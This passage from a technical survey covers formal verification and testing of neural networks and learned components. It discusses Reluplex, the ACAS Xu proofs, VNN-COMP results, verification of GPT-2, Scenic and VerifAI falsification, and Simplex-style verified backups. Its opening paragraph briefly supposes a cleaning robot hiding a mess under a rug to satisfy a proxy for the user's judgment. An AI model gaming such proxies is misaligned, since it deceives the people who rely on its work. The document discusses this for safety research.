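Scalable oversight has no counterpart in the Berkeley proposal. A verifier needs a property that a computer can evaluate, whereas scalable oversight is for goals that only people can judge. Amodei and colleagues give the example of how happy a user would be with a cleaned office after examining it in detail for a few hours. A cleaning robot can get this judgment only rarely, so it has to find substitutes that are easier to get. It might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good guide to the detailed judgment, and later that the amount of visible dirt is nearly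 as good. It would also have to learn when these substitutes stop being reliable, as when hiding a mess under the rug would please the user without making the office any cleaner.

Scale is the verification challenge that has no counterpart in the machine learning safety agenda. Verification researchers needed faster solvers and model checkers, and much of their field's progress had come from building them. Researchers who planned to train agents and measure their behavior did not need these tools.

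### The US government's report and research plan

In October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published two documents on AI. One of them, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), was a public report that drew on the Pittsburgh workshop, four other workshops, and 161 responses to a request for comments. Its section on safety and control quotes all five concrete problems with their cleaning-robot examples, and mentions that several workshop speakers had referred to the paper. The report uses the problems to illustrate what can go wrong when a system moves from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where its designers have not foreseen everything.

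The council looked to safety engineering for solutions. People who build aircraft, power plants and bridges already knew how to verify and validate a system, manage its risks, and make a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. But machine learning still relied heavily on intuition and trial and error. The council recommended that AI and safety professionals work together toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering".

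Both halves of this approach had support in the public comments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies long-term risks from AI, reprinted some of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. X, formerly Google X, had endorsed the five concrete problems as the right ones for companies to keep in mind. MIRI found the council's report "very promising", although the council thought that superintelligence should have little influence on current policy. The council argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on the risks of present systems and invest in research on longer-term ones. Amodei had said much the same about present systems at the workshop.

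Formal methods had little place in this combination. The section on safety and control uses "verification" in the general engineering sense and does not mention mathematical proof. Just before that section, the National Science and Technology Council reports Moore's opinion that extensive testing was the most effective safeguard because AI algorithms were so opaque. He thought developers should list the bad outcomes that could occur and write special tests for each. The attendee's notes show that Moore also talked about theorem proving, but the council left that out.

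The council's example was a photo-captioning program that had labeled some pictures of dark-skinned people "gorilla". The program was accurate on a high percentage of photos, so an overall test had not revealed the problem. Tests that looked specifically at human faces might have caught it. The example is a good argument for specialized tests, but it also shows their weakness, since someone has to think of a bad outcome before testing for it.

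The second document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federally funded research. Two speakers from the workshop helped prepare it. Jason Matheny, director of the government's research agency for intelligence, co-chaired the task force, and John Launchbury of DARPA was a member.

This plan came closer to merging the two agendas. It gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe, which correspond closely to a verifier's three inputs. Environments are too complex for anyone to examine every state, a problem with E. Systems that learn after deployment may behave unpredictably, a problem with S. Programmers may write down goals that differ from the ones they intended, a problem with Φ that also causes side effects and reward hacking. Finally, people's responses vary, and the Berkeley group had likewise counted human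 drivers among the hardest parts of E to model.

Like Russell and colleagues in 2015, the National Science and Technology Council distinguished between meeting a formal specification and meeting users' needs, and called for new methods for both. It expected that systems operating on their own for long periods might have to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults. Its example was a 2003 NASA program that uses data to detect unusual behavior in spacecraft and aircraft. NASA developed the program because existing model-based methods were inadequate. As a runtime monitor, the program fits part of the Berkeley proposal, but it does not prove anything about the systems it monitors.

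In the plan's chapter on safety, the council explicitly demanded proof only for much more speculative systems. It wanted the values of AI systems that begin to rewrite their own software to be "provably resistant" to such changes. The chapter's list of literature on AI safety includes "Concrete Problems" and the priorities of Russell and colleagues, but not the Berkeley proposal.

The council called for more investment in AI safety and security, but the plan's two formal recommendations were about coordinating AI research in general and studying the supply of researchers. Neither created a program for the two groups to work together.

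## Could a trained neural network be verified?

Amodei and colleagues had called formal verification of modern machine learning "often not feasible". A trained neural network at first looks easier to verify than an operating system, because once training stops, a typical image classifier is a fixed series of arithmetic operations without loops. Its units are arranged in layers, and each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies an "activation function" to the sum. Verification researchers have mostly studied the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Most of the difficulty in verifying these networks comes from the ReLU's switch between those two cases.

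### A network with two ReLUs

Let the input x be any number from −1 to 1, and let the network compute

- a = ReLU(x),
- b = ReLU(−x),
- y = a + b.

Is y always at most 1.5? Trying some inputs suggests that it is, but there are infinitely many of them.

The method that requires the least computation uses interval bounds, working out a range for each value from the ranges of the values before it. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1, so their sum y is between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but useless here, because 2 is more than 1.5. For y to be 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method doesn't rule this out because it bounds a and b separately, even though both depend on the same x.

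Splitting into cases solves the problem. If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds. Within each case, the ReLUs reduce to linear arithmetic, which standard algorithms handle quickly.

Verifying a ReLU network is hard because the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. If a network has n inputs between −1 and 1 and each feeds its own ReLU, all 2ⁿ combinations of on and off can occur. A verifier that treats them one by one must solve 2ⁿ linear problems. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

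### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

In February 2017, eight months after "Concrete Problems", Katz, Barrett and three colleagues at Stanford University published *Reluplex*, which describes a solver that puts off splitting for as long as it can. The solver is built on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and stay within given bounds.

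The simplex method starts from values that satisfy the equations but may break some of the bounds, such as all zeros. It then picks a variable that is out of bounds and moves it back. Some variables are defined in terms of the others, so the algorithm cannot move them directly. It first rewrites the equations to swap such a variable with one it can move. The move may push another variable out of bounds, which the algorithm repairs next. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can change within its own bounds to bring it back, the problem has no solution.

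Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. The search then goes as follows:

1. Repair any variable that is out of bounds, as in the simplex method.
2. If a ReLU's output doesn't match its input, change one of them to fit the other.
3. If the same ReLU keeps needing repair (five times, in the experiments), split into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.
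4. Stop with a counterexample if every bound and every ReLU is satisfied. If all cases turn out to have no solution, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this with equations for the two-ReLU network above. They limit x to between 0 and 1 and ask whether y can be between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero, so y is too small, and the solver raises it to 0.5. Since y = a + b, it also raises a to 0.5. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, so the solver raises the input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. The second ReLU has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is already right, so the solver has found a solution without splitting.

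To prove the original claim, that y is at most 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1, Reluplex looks for a solution with y ≥ 1.5. There isn't one, so the repairs never finish, and the solver eventually splits on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is on, x is at least 0, so the second ReLU is off. That leaves y = x ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. The other case fails in the same way, so splitting on one ReLU settles both. Katz and colleagues often saw this on real networks, where splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to fix all the others.

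In theory, Reluplex is sound and complete, meaning that it never approves a false property and, given enough time, can settle every property of a ReLU network. The actual program uses floating-point numbers, which are rounded, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

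### Why some networks will stay hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that could always quickly find a counterexample, or show that none exists, would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Suppose the formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and let the inputs p, q and r be 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause, the network computes

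c = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)).

If any of the three parts of the clause is true, the ReLU's input is zero or negative and c is 1. Otherwise, c is 0. The network computes c for each of the m clauses and adds up the results. The total can reach m only if some choice of inputs makes every clause true. Verifying whether the total can reach m therefore means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, which is the SAT problem.

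One detail of the construction is wrong, but it is easy to fix and the theorem still holds. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude those values. For a small number ε, the paper requires ReLU(ε − p) + ReLU(p − 1 + ε) to be between 0 and ε. This doesn't exclude p = 1/2, where the sum is 0. One fix is to require p − ReLU(2p − 1) to be at most 0, which, for p between 0 and 1, is true only at p = 0 and p = 1.

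NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and engineers use SAT solvers even though SAT is also NP-complete. Experiments are needed to determine how well a verifier works on the networks people actually build.

### The aircraft collision avoidance study

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, and these took up less than 3 megabytes.

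Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. There is a separate network for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers.

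Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple properties, with a four-hour limit for each. Two well-known SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none. Two others solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

They then checked ten properties that matter to a pilot. Seven of them were:

| Situation | Property | Result | Time for finished tests |
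|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | The score for "clear" stays below a fixed limit | True for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Much the same | "Clear" is never the worst option | True for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | The advice is never "clear" | Both true for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and coming from the left | The advice is "strong right" | True for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
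| Large vertical separation | The advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The other three properties concerned one network each. Reluplex proved all three, and the slowest proof took 50 hours. Across all 171 tests, Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36, and ran out of time in 5. The finished tests took about ten days of computing. The greatest depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks tested for each property, ranged from 21 to 69, and no test came anywhere near 300.

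When a property was refuted, someone who knew the system still had to judge whether the fault lay in the network or the property. The counterexample to the last property in the table exposed a real fault in the network, an input for which its advice disagreed with the original lookup table. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. In the 35 networks where "clear" could be the worst option, however, the developers decided that the networks were fine and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away.

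Katz and colleagues also tested one of the networks for local robustness, meaning that the advice for a given input stays the same when each of the five numbers changes by at most δ. The proof time depended heavily on δ. For one of the five inputs they tried, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and four hours with δ = 0.1. They could also state a global version, which compares two copies of a network on every pair of nearby inputs, but could prove it only for small networks.

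This was a considerable advance, though it hardly contradicts "often not feasible". An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the networks in the emergency brake that Seshia and colleagues studied had up to 60 million. The properties also concern one piece of advice at a time. None of them establishes that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, a problem Katz and colleagues left for future work.

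### Other early methods and their guarantees

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella built the first verifier for neural networks in 2010. Their networks used a smooth activation function, the sigmoid, which they replaced with an approximation made of straight pieces so that an SMT solver could handle it. If the solver returned a counterexample that was not a counterexample for the real network, they made the approximation finer and tried again. A proof covered every input in the chosen region, but their networks had only about ten hidden units, and Katz and colleagues put the method's limit at 20.

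In October 2016, before Reluplex, Xiaowei Huang, Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues took a different approach to finding adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Their method replaces the infinitely many images near a given one with a finite set, and searches that set layer by layer for a change of label. It worked on networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, which were far beyond what Reluplex could process. The guarantee was weaker, because a search that finds nothing establishes safety only if the finite set adequately represents all the images in between. The method also assumes that only some of the network's units matter for each image, so it could miss an attack that works through the others.

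Abstract interpretation gives up a different part of the guarantee, completeness. The verifier passes a simple shape through the network one layer at a time, ensuring that the shape always contains every value the network could produce. If the final shape contains no bad output, the property is true. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce that output. Such a verifier can be sound, but it may fail to prove a true property. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says these techniques "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

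Intervals, the simplest shape, failed on the two-ReLU network, but a shape that includes each ReLU's relation to x gives a much tighter bound. On the range from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, so y is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting. In 2018 researchers at ETH Zurich introduced AI2, a tool that used abstract interpretation to verify image classifiers. It worked on convolutional networks, a standard design for images that the original Reluplex did not support. For comparison with Huang's method, PyRAT, a current tool based on abstract interpretation, can prove some properties of an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters.

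Engineers can also make the network easier to verify. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, wrote that the state of the art was still "limited to small systems" and that practical use would require verifying networks with thousands of neurons or more. They recommended low-precision arithmetic, and ReLUs instead of smooth activation functions. In their experience, many narrow layers were also easier to verify than a few wide ones. The developers of ACAS Xu had divided its work among 45 small networks because of hardware limits, which also made verification easier. Other researchers began training networks so that their bounds would be easy to prove.

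### Proofs near chosen points

Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, machine learning researchers who worked on adversarial examples, wanted verification to succeed. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), they explained that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs on which a network fails, whereas security requires an upper bound. A network that withstands one attack may also fail against another that requires more computation. They expected that any real guarantee for machine learning under attack would almost certainly come from formal verification.

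But they pointed out that existing verifiers proved only that a network gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a chosen point. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover the next photograph, and nobody can list in advance all the photographs a car will take. The distance is also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep it small so that everyone agrees the label should not change, but the real set of stop sign images is much larger and has no simple shape. A photograph of the same sign taken from a step to the left may differ from the first in every pixel.

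This criticism applies to Huang's method and to the robustness tests on ACAS Xu, but it applies less to the ten ACAS Xu properties, which cover whole regions such as "intruder directly ahead". Katz and colleagues could define those regions because each input is a physical quantity like distance or speed. Regions of camera images can't be defined this way, because no range of pixel values means "pedestrian ahead". This obstacle, which a faster solver would not remove, also led Seshia and colleagues to leave the object recognizer without a specification of its own.

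### How large a network can researchers verify now?

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, which runs them all on cloud computers of similar cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for thirteen tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to compute straight-line bounds like the ones above, adjusts the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose. In the main part of the competition, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%.

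That percentage depends on which problems people submit, so individual benchmarks are more informative. These are some of the winner's results:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
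| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifying ACAS Xu has become routine. Three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, while in 2017 some of these proofs took days and others never finished. Better hardware must account for part of the improvement, but it would not by itself cut 50 hours to two minutes.

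A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 2,000 times the size of the vision transformers, yet the winner proved every VGGNet16 property and left more than a third of the transformer cases unresolved. One reason is that the VGGNet16 cases vary greatly in how much of the image may change. Some allow changes to all 150,528 input values, while others allow changes to only one pixel, which probably cannot switch most of the network's ReLUs on or off. There are also only 18 VGGNet16 cases. Saying that the winner "verified a network with 138 million parameters" would be accurate but would suggest a much stronger result.

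No tool proved that any of the traffic sign networks satisfied the property being checked. These networks recognize German road signs, and their weights or activations are restricted to +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 cases, which shows that the networks violated the property in those cases.

Nearly all the image benchmarks still test the property that Goodfellow and Papernot described, whether a label stays the same near a chosen image. A few avoid relying on a chosen image by putting a second network in front of the one they verify. In one benchmark, the front network generates pictures of a taxiway from an aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. The verifier can then work with ranges of positions and angles instead of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 cases. The proofs are about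 generated pictures, so they apply to a real camera only as far as those pictures resemble the camera's images.

The verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains only 10 for a right one, but Ladner and colleagues still counted 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had none. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. When a tool reports that a property is false, the organizers can check by running the network on the counterexample, but when it reports that a property is true, they usually have nothing to check unless another tool disagrees. They eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that a separate program can verify.

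### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, and their central operation, attention, is harder to verify than a ReLU. A verifier can split a ReLU network into cases according to which units are on, and the network is linear in each case. Attention gives every word in the text a weight and takes a weighted average. It computes the weights by multiplying pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, applying an exponential function, and dividing by the total. No split into cases, however fine, makes this computation linear, and every weight depends on all the others.

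*Vertex-Softmax* (2026), a paper on tighter bounds for this operation, notes that exact methods work on small examples but do not scale to full attention. According to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), researchers have addressed transformer verification only "sparingly so far".

The transformers in the competition are small even by the standards of 2017. They have two or three layers and classify about 60% of small photographs correctly. Each case allows every color value in an image to change by at most 1/255, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, against 123 for the overall winner. ACT's result is hard to evaluate because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answered "true" every time would probably not be caught. ACT gave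 ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

The largest attempt to verify a whole language model used the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the next word GPT-2 predicts stays the same when those numbers change slightly. They know of no earlier check of this kind at that size. By their own calibration, the changes they study are typically 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word, so the result doesn't cover replacing even one word with a synonym.

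It is also not quite a proof. Zhang and colleagues approximate the whole network by a linear function and add a margin for the error, which they estimate from samples and double to be safe. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and size of change, 150 of them on GPT-2, found no counterexample to their certificates. This is good evidence, but of the kind that testing provides. They also describe a strict bound on the error, but it is much looser. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases, while attacks suggested that as many as 91% might be certifiable. Each example took about 45 minutes.

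Other researchers verify one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with five language models of up to about 2 billion parameters. They wanted to bound how far a layer can differ from the simpler network used to interpret it when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. Verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so the researchers could not follow the whole range of altered sentences from the input to a given layer. Instead, they ran the model on altered sentences and built a region around the values observed at that layer. The bound is strict within this region, but nobody has proved that the region contains everything the earlier layers could produce.

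They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time. A perfect verifier would therefore report that the model is not robust for many sentences.

The competition includes one benchmark about the safety of chatbots, which avoids the problem of size by leaving the language model out of the proof and verifying only a small network that classifies its output. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network, which has 128 ReLUs, then decides whether, for example, the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each of 1,080 sentences, the verifier has to prove or refute that the small network gives the right answer throughout a box that contains the numbers for the sentence and its paraphrases. Two tools settled every case, proving 418 and refuting 662.

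## How was a whole system with a learned part checked?

Verification tools in 2017 could not handle a network large enough to recognize objects on a road, and nobody had a specification to verify such a network against. The Berkeley researchers therefore studied the whole vehicle instead of trying to verify the network. They searched in simulation for cases where the network's mistakes made the vehicle violate a requirement that engineers can write down, such as keeping its distance. They also worked on vehicles that stay safe when a learned part fails.

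### Scoring a simulated drive

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. The Berkeley proposal recommended logics of this kind, which give a requirement a numerical score, called the robustness, as well as a truth value. For a comparison such as "distance > 5 m", the score at each moment is the distance minus 5. "Always" takes the smallest score over time and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "not" reverses the sign.

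Suppose a car must always stay more than 5 m from the vehicle ahead, and its distances during a drive are 12, 8, 6 and 7 m. The margins are 7, 3, 1 and 2 m, and the score is the smallest of these, 1 m. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) gives an example with "eventually", in which a car must reach 80 km/h within ten seconds. A run that peaks at 100 km/h in that time scores 20 km/h.

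A falsifier needs the score to guide its search for a drive that scores below zero. With only true-or-false results, a drive that passes with a margin of 7 m looks the same as one that passes with a margin of 10 cm, so the results can't guide the search toward a failure.

The score also depends on the units. If a requirement combines a distance with a speed limit, a margin of 1 m counts the same as a margin of 1 km/h, and rescaling either one can redirect the search.

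### Dividing the search for a crash

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applied falsification to an automatic emergency brake. The simulated car approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance once it is below 30 m. Beyond that, the car relies on a camera and a neural network that classifies the image. If the network detects an obstacle, the brake system enters a warning mode. The requirement is that the distance never falls to zero.

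The car can start at any speed up to 40 mph and any distance up to 60 m, and the camera can produce an astronomical number of images. Dreossi and colleagues made the search manageable by dividing it:

1. Simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and map the speeds and distances at which it crashes anyway.
2. Make the same map with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Pick out the starting points that are safe on the first map but lead to a crash on the second. In this "region of uncertainty", the classifier's answer matters.
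4. Test the real network by itself on pictures that match this region.
5. Run the whole simulation with the mistakes this turns up.

The two maps need only a speed and a distance, not images. To make the images, the researchers placed a car on a desert road and varied its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tried 1,000 combinations on each of two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, between the lanes.

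One starting point in the region of uncertainty was 25 mph at 40 m. With a dark picture of a car in the middle of the road, the simulation scored −24.60, meaning the simulated car ended up 24.6 m past the point of impact. At 27 mph and 45 m, the score was −23.86 with the other car in the middle of the road and 9.09 with it to one side. A real car can stop from 25 mph in much less than the 30 m that the radar covers, so the crash probably depends on how the simplified model brakes as well as on AlexNet's mistake.

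Some mistakes were harmless. Inception-v3 missed a car in one isolated case, but the car was 4.88 m away, and at that distance the brake relies on radar. A test of the network alone would count this the same as any other failure. The later journal version of the study adds a simulated car whose brake depends entirely on a network trained to detect cows. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images, but in most of the simulations with pictures it misclassified, the car hit the cow.

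Dreossi and colleagues wrote that for systems like these, "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". Even their two maps came from sampled simulations. The division also assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is the worst case, but in some vehicles one that keeps changing its answer could do more harm. They thought a proof might be possible if a verifier could prove the two simplified models safe wherever they appeared safe, and if there were a systematic way to cover the region of uncertainty.

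### Writing down the street

A falsifier needs scenes to search, but if a program places a dozen cars at random, some will face sideways and others will overlap. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing plausible scenes. Each Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and a simulator or video game turns each scene into an image.

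The shortest program has two lines, plus one that loads the road map. `ego = Car` creates the car that carries the camera, and `Car` adds another. By default, each car is placed at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The programmer writes `Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (20, 40)` to put the second car 20 to 40 m ahead of the first and up to 10 m to either side.

Programmers can also state conditions, such as `require car2 can see ego`, which makes the second car face roughly toward the camera in every scene. With `require[0.5]`, the condition must hold at least half the time, so Scenic enforces it with probability 0.5 for each scene and otherwise ignores it. If the condition would hold in 40% of scenes anyway, it now holds in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of them. These two kinds of condition are the hard and soft constraints of control improvisation, and the rest of the program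 controls the randomness in more detail.

Scenic generates scenes until one satisfies every condition. If no scene can, it never stops. In the experiments, every reasonable program produced a scene within several hundred tries, which took a few seconds.

Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to investigate why squeezeDet, a network that detects cars, had found three cars in a picture of one. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest. They measured precision, the share of reported cars that are really there, which was 33% for the original picture. Precision averaged 50.5% when they varied only the background and 80.3% when they varied the car's model and color. Further variations showed that the network did badly when the car was close to the camera.

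They then replaced a tenth of the training images with new scenes of close cars. Precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, but recall (the share of actual cars the network detects) fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. When they instead used cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original picture, precision fell to 78.7%, probably because the network learned too much from that one picture.

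The 2018 version of Scenic described still scenes. *Scenic* (2020) extends the language to scenes with moving cars and people. Researchers still use it. *ScenicRules* (2026) is a driving benchmark with scenarios written in Scenic, and *VAST* (2026) connects the language to Autoware, a program for autonomous driving.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that combines Scenic with falsification. The user supplies a simulator, the code that controls the vehicle, a description of the surroundings and a requirement. VerifAI chooses a scene, runs the simulator and scores the result. Some of its search methods spread scenes evenly, and others use earlier scores to concentrate on scenes where failure is most likely.

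In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the lane change was supposed to begin 15 m from them. VerifAI could vary the cars' positions, the broken-down car's color, and the moving car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car behind them was orange, so the lane change began too late and the cars collided.

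Dreossi and colleagues also recreated a March 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a driver turning left hit an autonomous car. Two lanes of stopped traffic had hidden the cars from each other. By varying the two cars' starting positions, the researchers could work out how early a "smart intersection" would have to warn the autonomous car to reliably prevent the crash.

### Retraining on counterexamples

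Once a falsifier has found failures, engineers can add them to the training data. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) tested how much this helps. They trained the squeezeDet network on 1,500 artificial road pictures, made by pasting one to three cars onto photographs of roads and adjusting properties such as brightness. On another 750 such pictures, the network's precision and recall were both about 98%.

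The researchers then searched for pictures on which precision or recall was below 75%. They added 750 of these counterexamples to the training set and kept others for testing. For comparison, they used a standard method that crops, flips and blurs half of the original pictures. The table gives results on a mixed test set of counterexamples to the original network.

| Change to the training data | Precision | Recall |
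|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Standard alterations | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples from a random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples from an evenly spread search | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 250 pictures chosen with an "error table" | 76.6% | 88.1% |

An error table lists the features of each failure, such as the car model, the background and the brightness, so that researchers can look for patterns. The network often failed on a narrow bridge in a forest and in an indoor parking lot. By searching where such features occurred together, the researchers found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 in a random search. They also concluded from one table that the network did not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. That combination appeared in only 13 of 500 counterexamples, which is weak support for such a general conclusion.

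The comparison is biased toward counterexamples, because the test pictures came from the same kinds of search as the added training pictures. Still, retraining on counterexamples did not make the network worse on ordinary pictures. All the pictures were artificial, so the experiment did not show whether the network would improve on images from a real camera.

The researchers also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. Collecting counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth round after more than 50 hours. They describe this growing difficulty as an informal measure of increasing assurance. Although failures became rarer, the network's precision on each round's new counterexamples, measured before retraining, fell from 70% in the first round to 59% in the second and 53% in the third.

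### A verified backup

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed long before these studies, does not require the complex part of a system to be correct. Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They allow the fast program only to reorder the items in the list, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

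It may be impossible to tell whether a vehicle's steering command is correct, but a monitor can check whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe after that command. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller runs complex software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

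*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that applies this design to drones, and proves that it works under stated assumptions. The monitor runs at regular intervals of length Δ. Each time, it checks whether the drone could hit an obstacle within the next 2Δ if the unverified controller gave the worst possible commands. If so, the backup takes over.

If even the worst commands could not cause a collision within 2Δ, where Δ is the time between checks, the unverified controller keeps control until the next check. The drone then still has at least Δ before it could hit anything, so the backup has time to act. Engineers have already proved that the backup avoids obstacles, and it returns control only where the same 2Δ condition holds. The drone therefore never hits anything. This argument doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works, so that controller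 can be a neural network of any size.

Adding the backup slows flight somewhat. On a short simulated course, an unverified autopilot took 10 seconds but could hit obstacles. The backup alone took 24 seconds, and the two together took 14. Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight. The backup took control 109 times to avoid a possible failure, and the unverified controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

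The drone also crashed 34 times. In every case the monitor had switched to the backup program, but the computer did not run it in time. The proof assumes that the backup runs on time, and Sha had listed timing among the things engineers must verify. Desai and colleagues expected an operating system with guaranteed timing to prevent these crashes.

Their proof also assumes that the drone knows its position within fixed bounds, that it has a complete map of the obstacles, that nothing else moves, and that there is no wind. These assumptions seriously limit the method's use in self-driving cars. Simplex can protect a car against a bad steering network, but if the car detects pedestrians only with a learned recognizer, the monitor will miss any pedestrian the recognizer misses.

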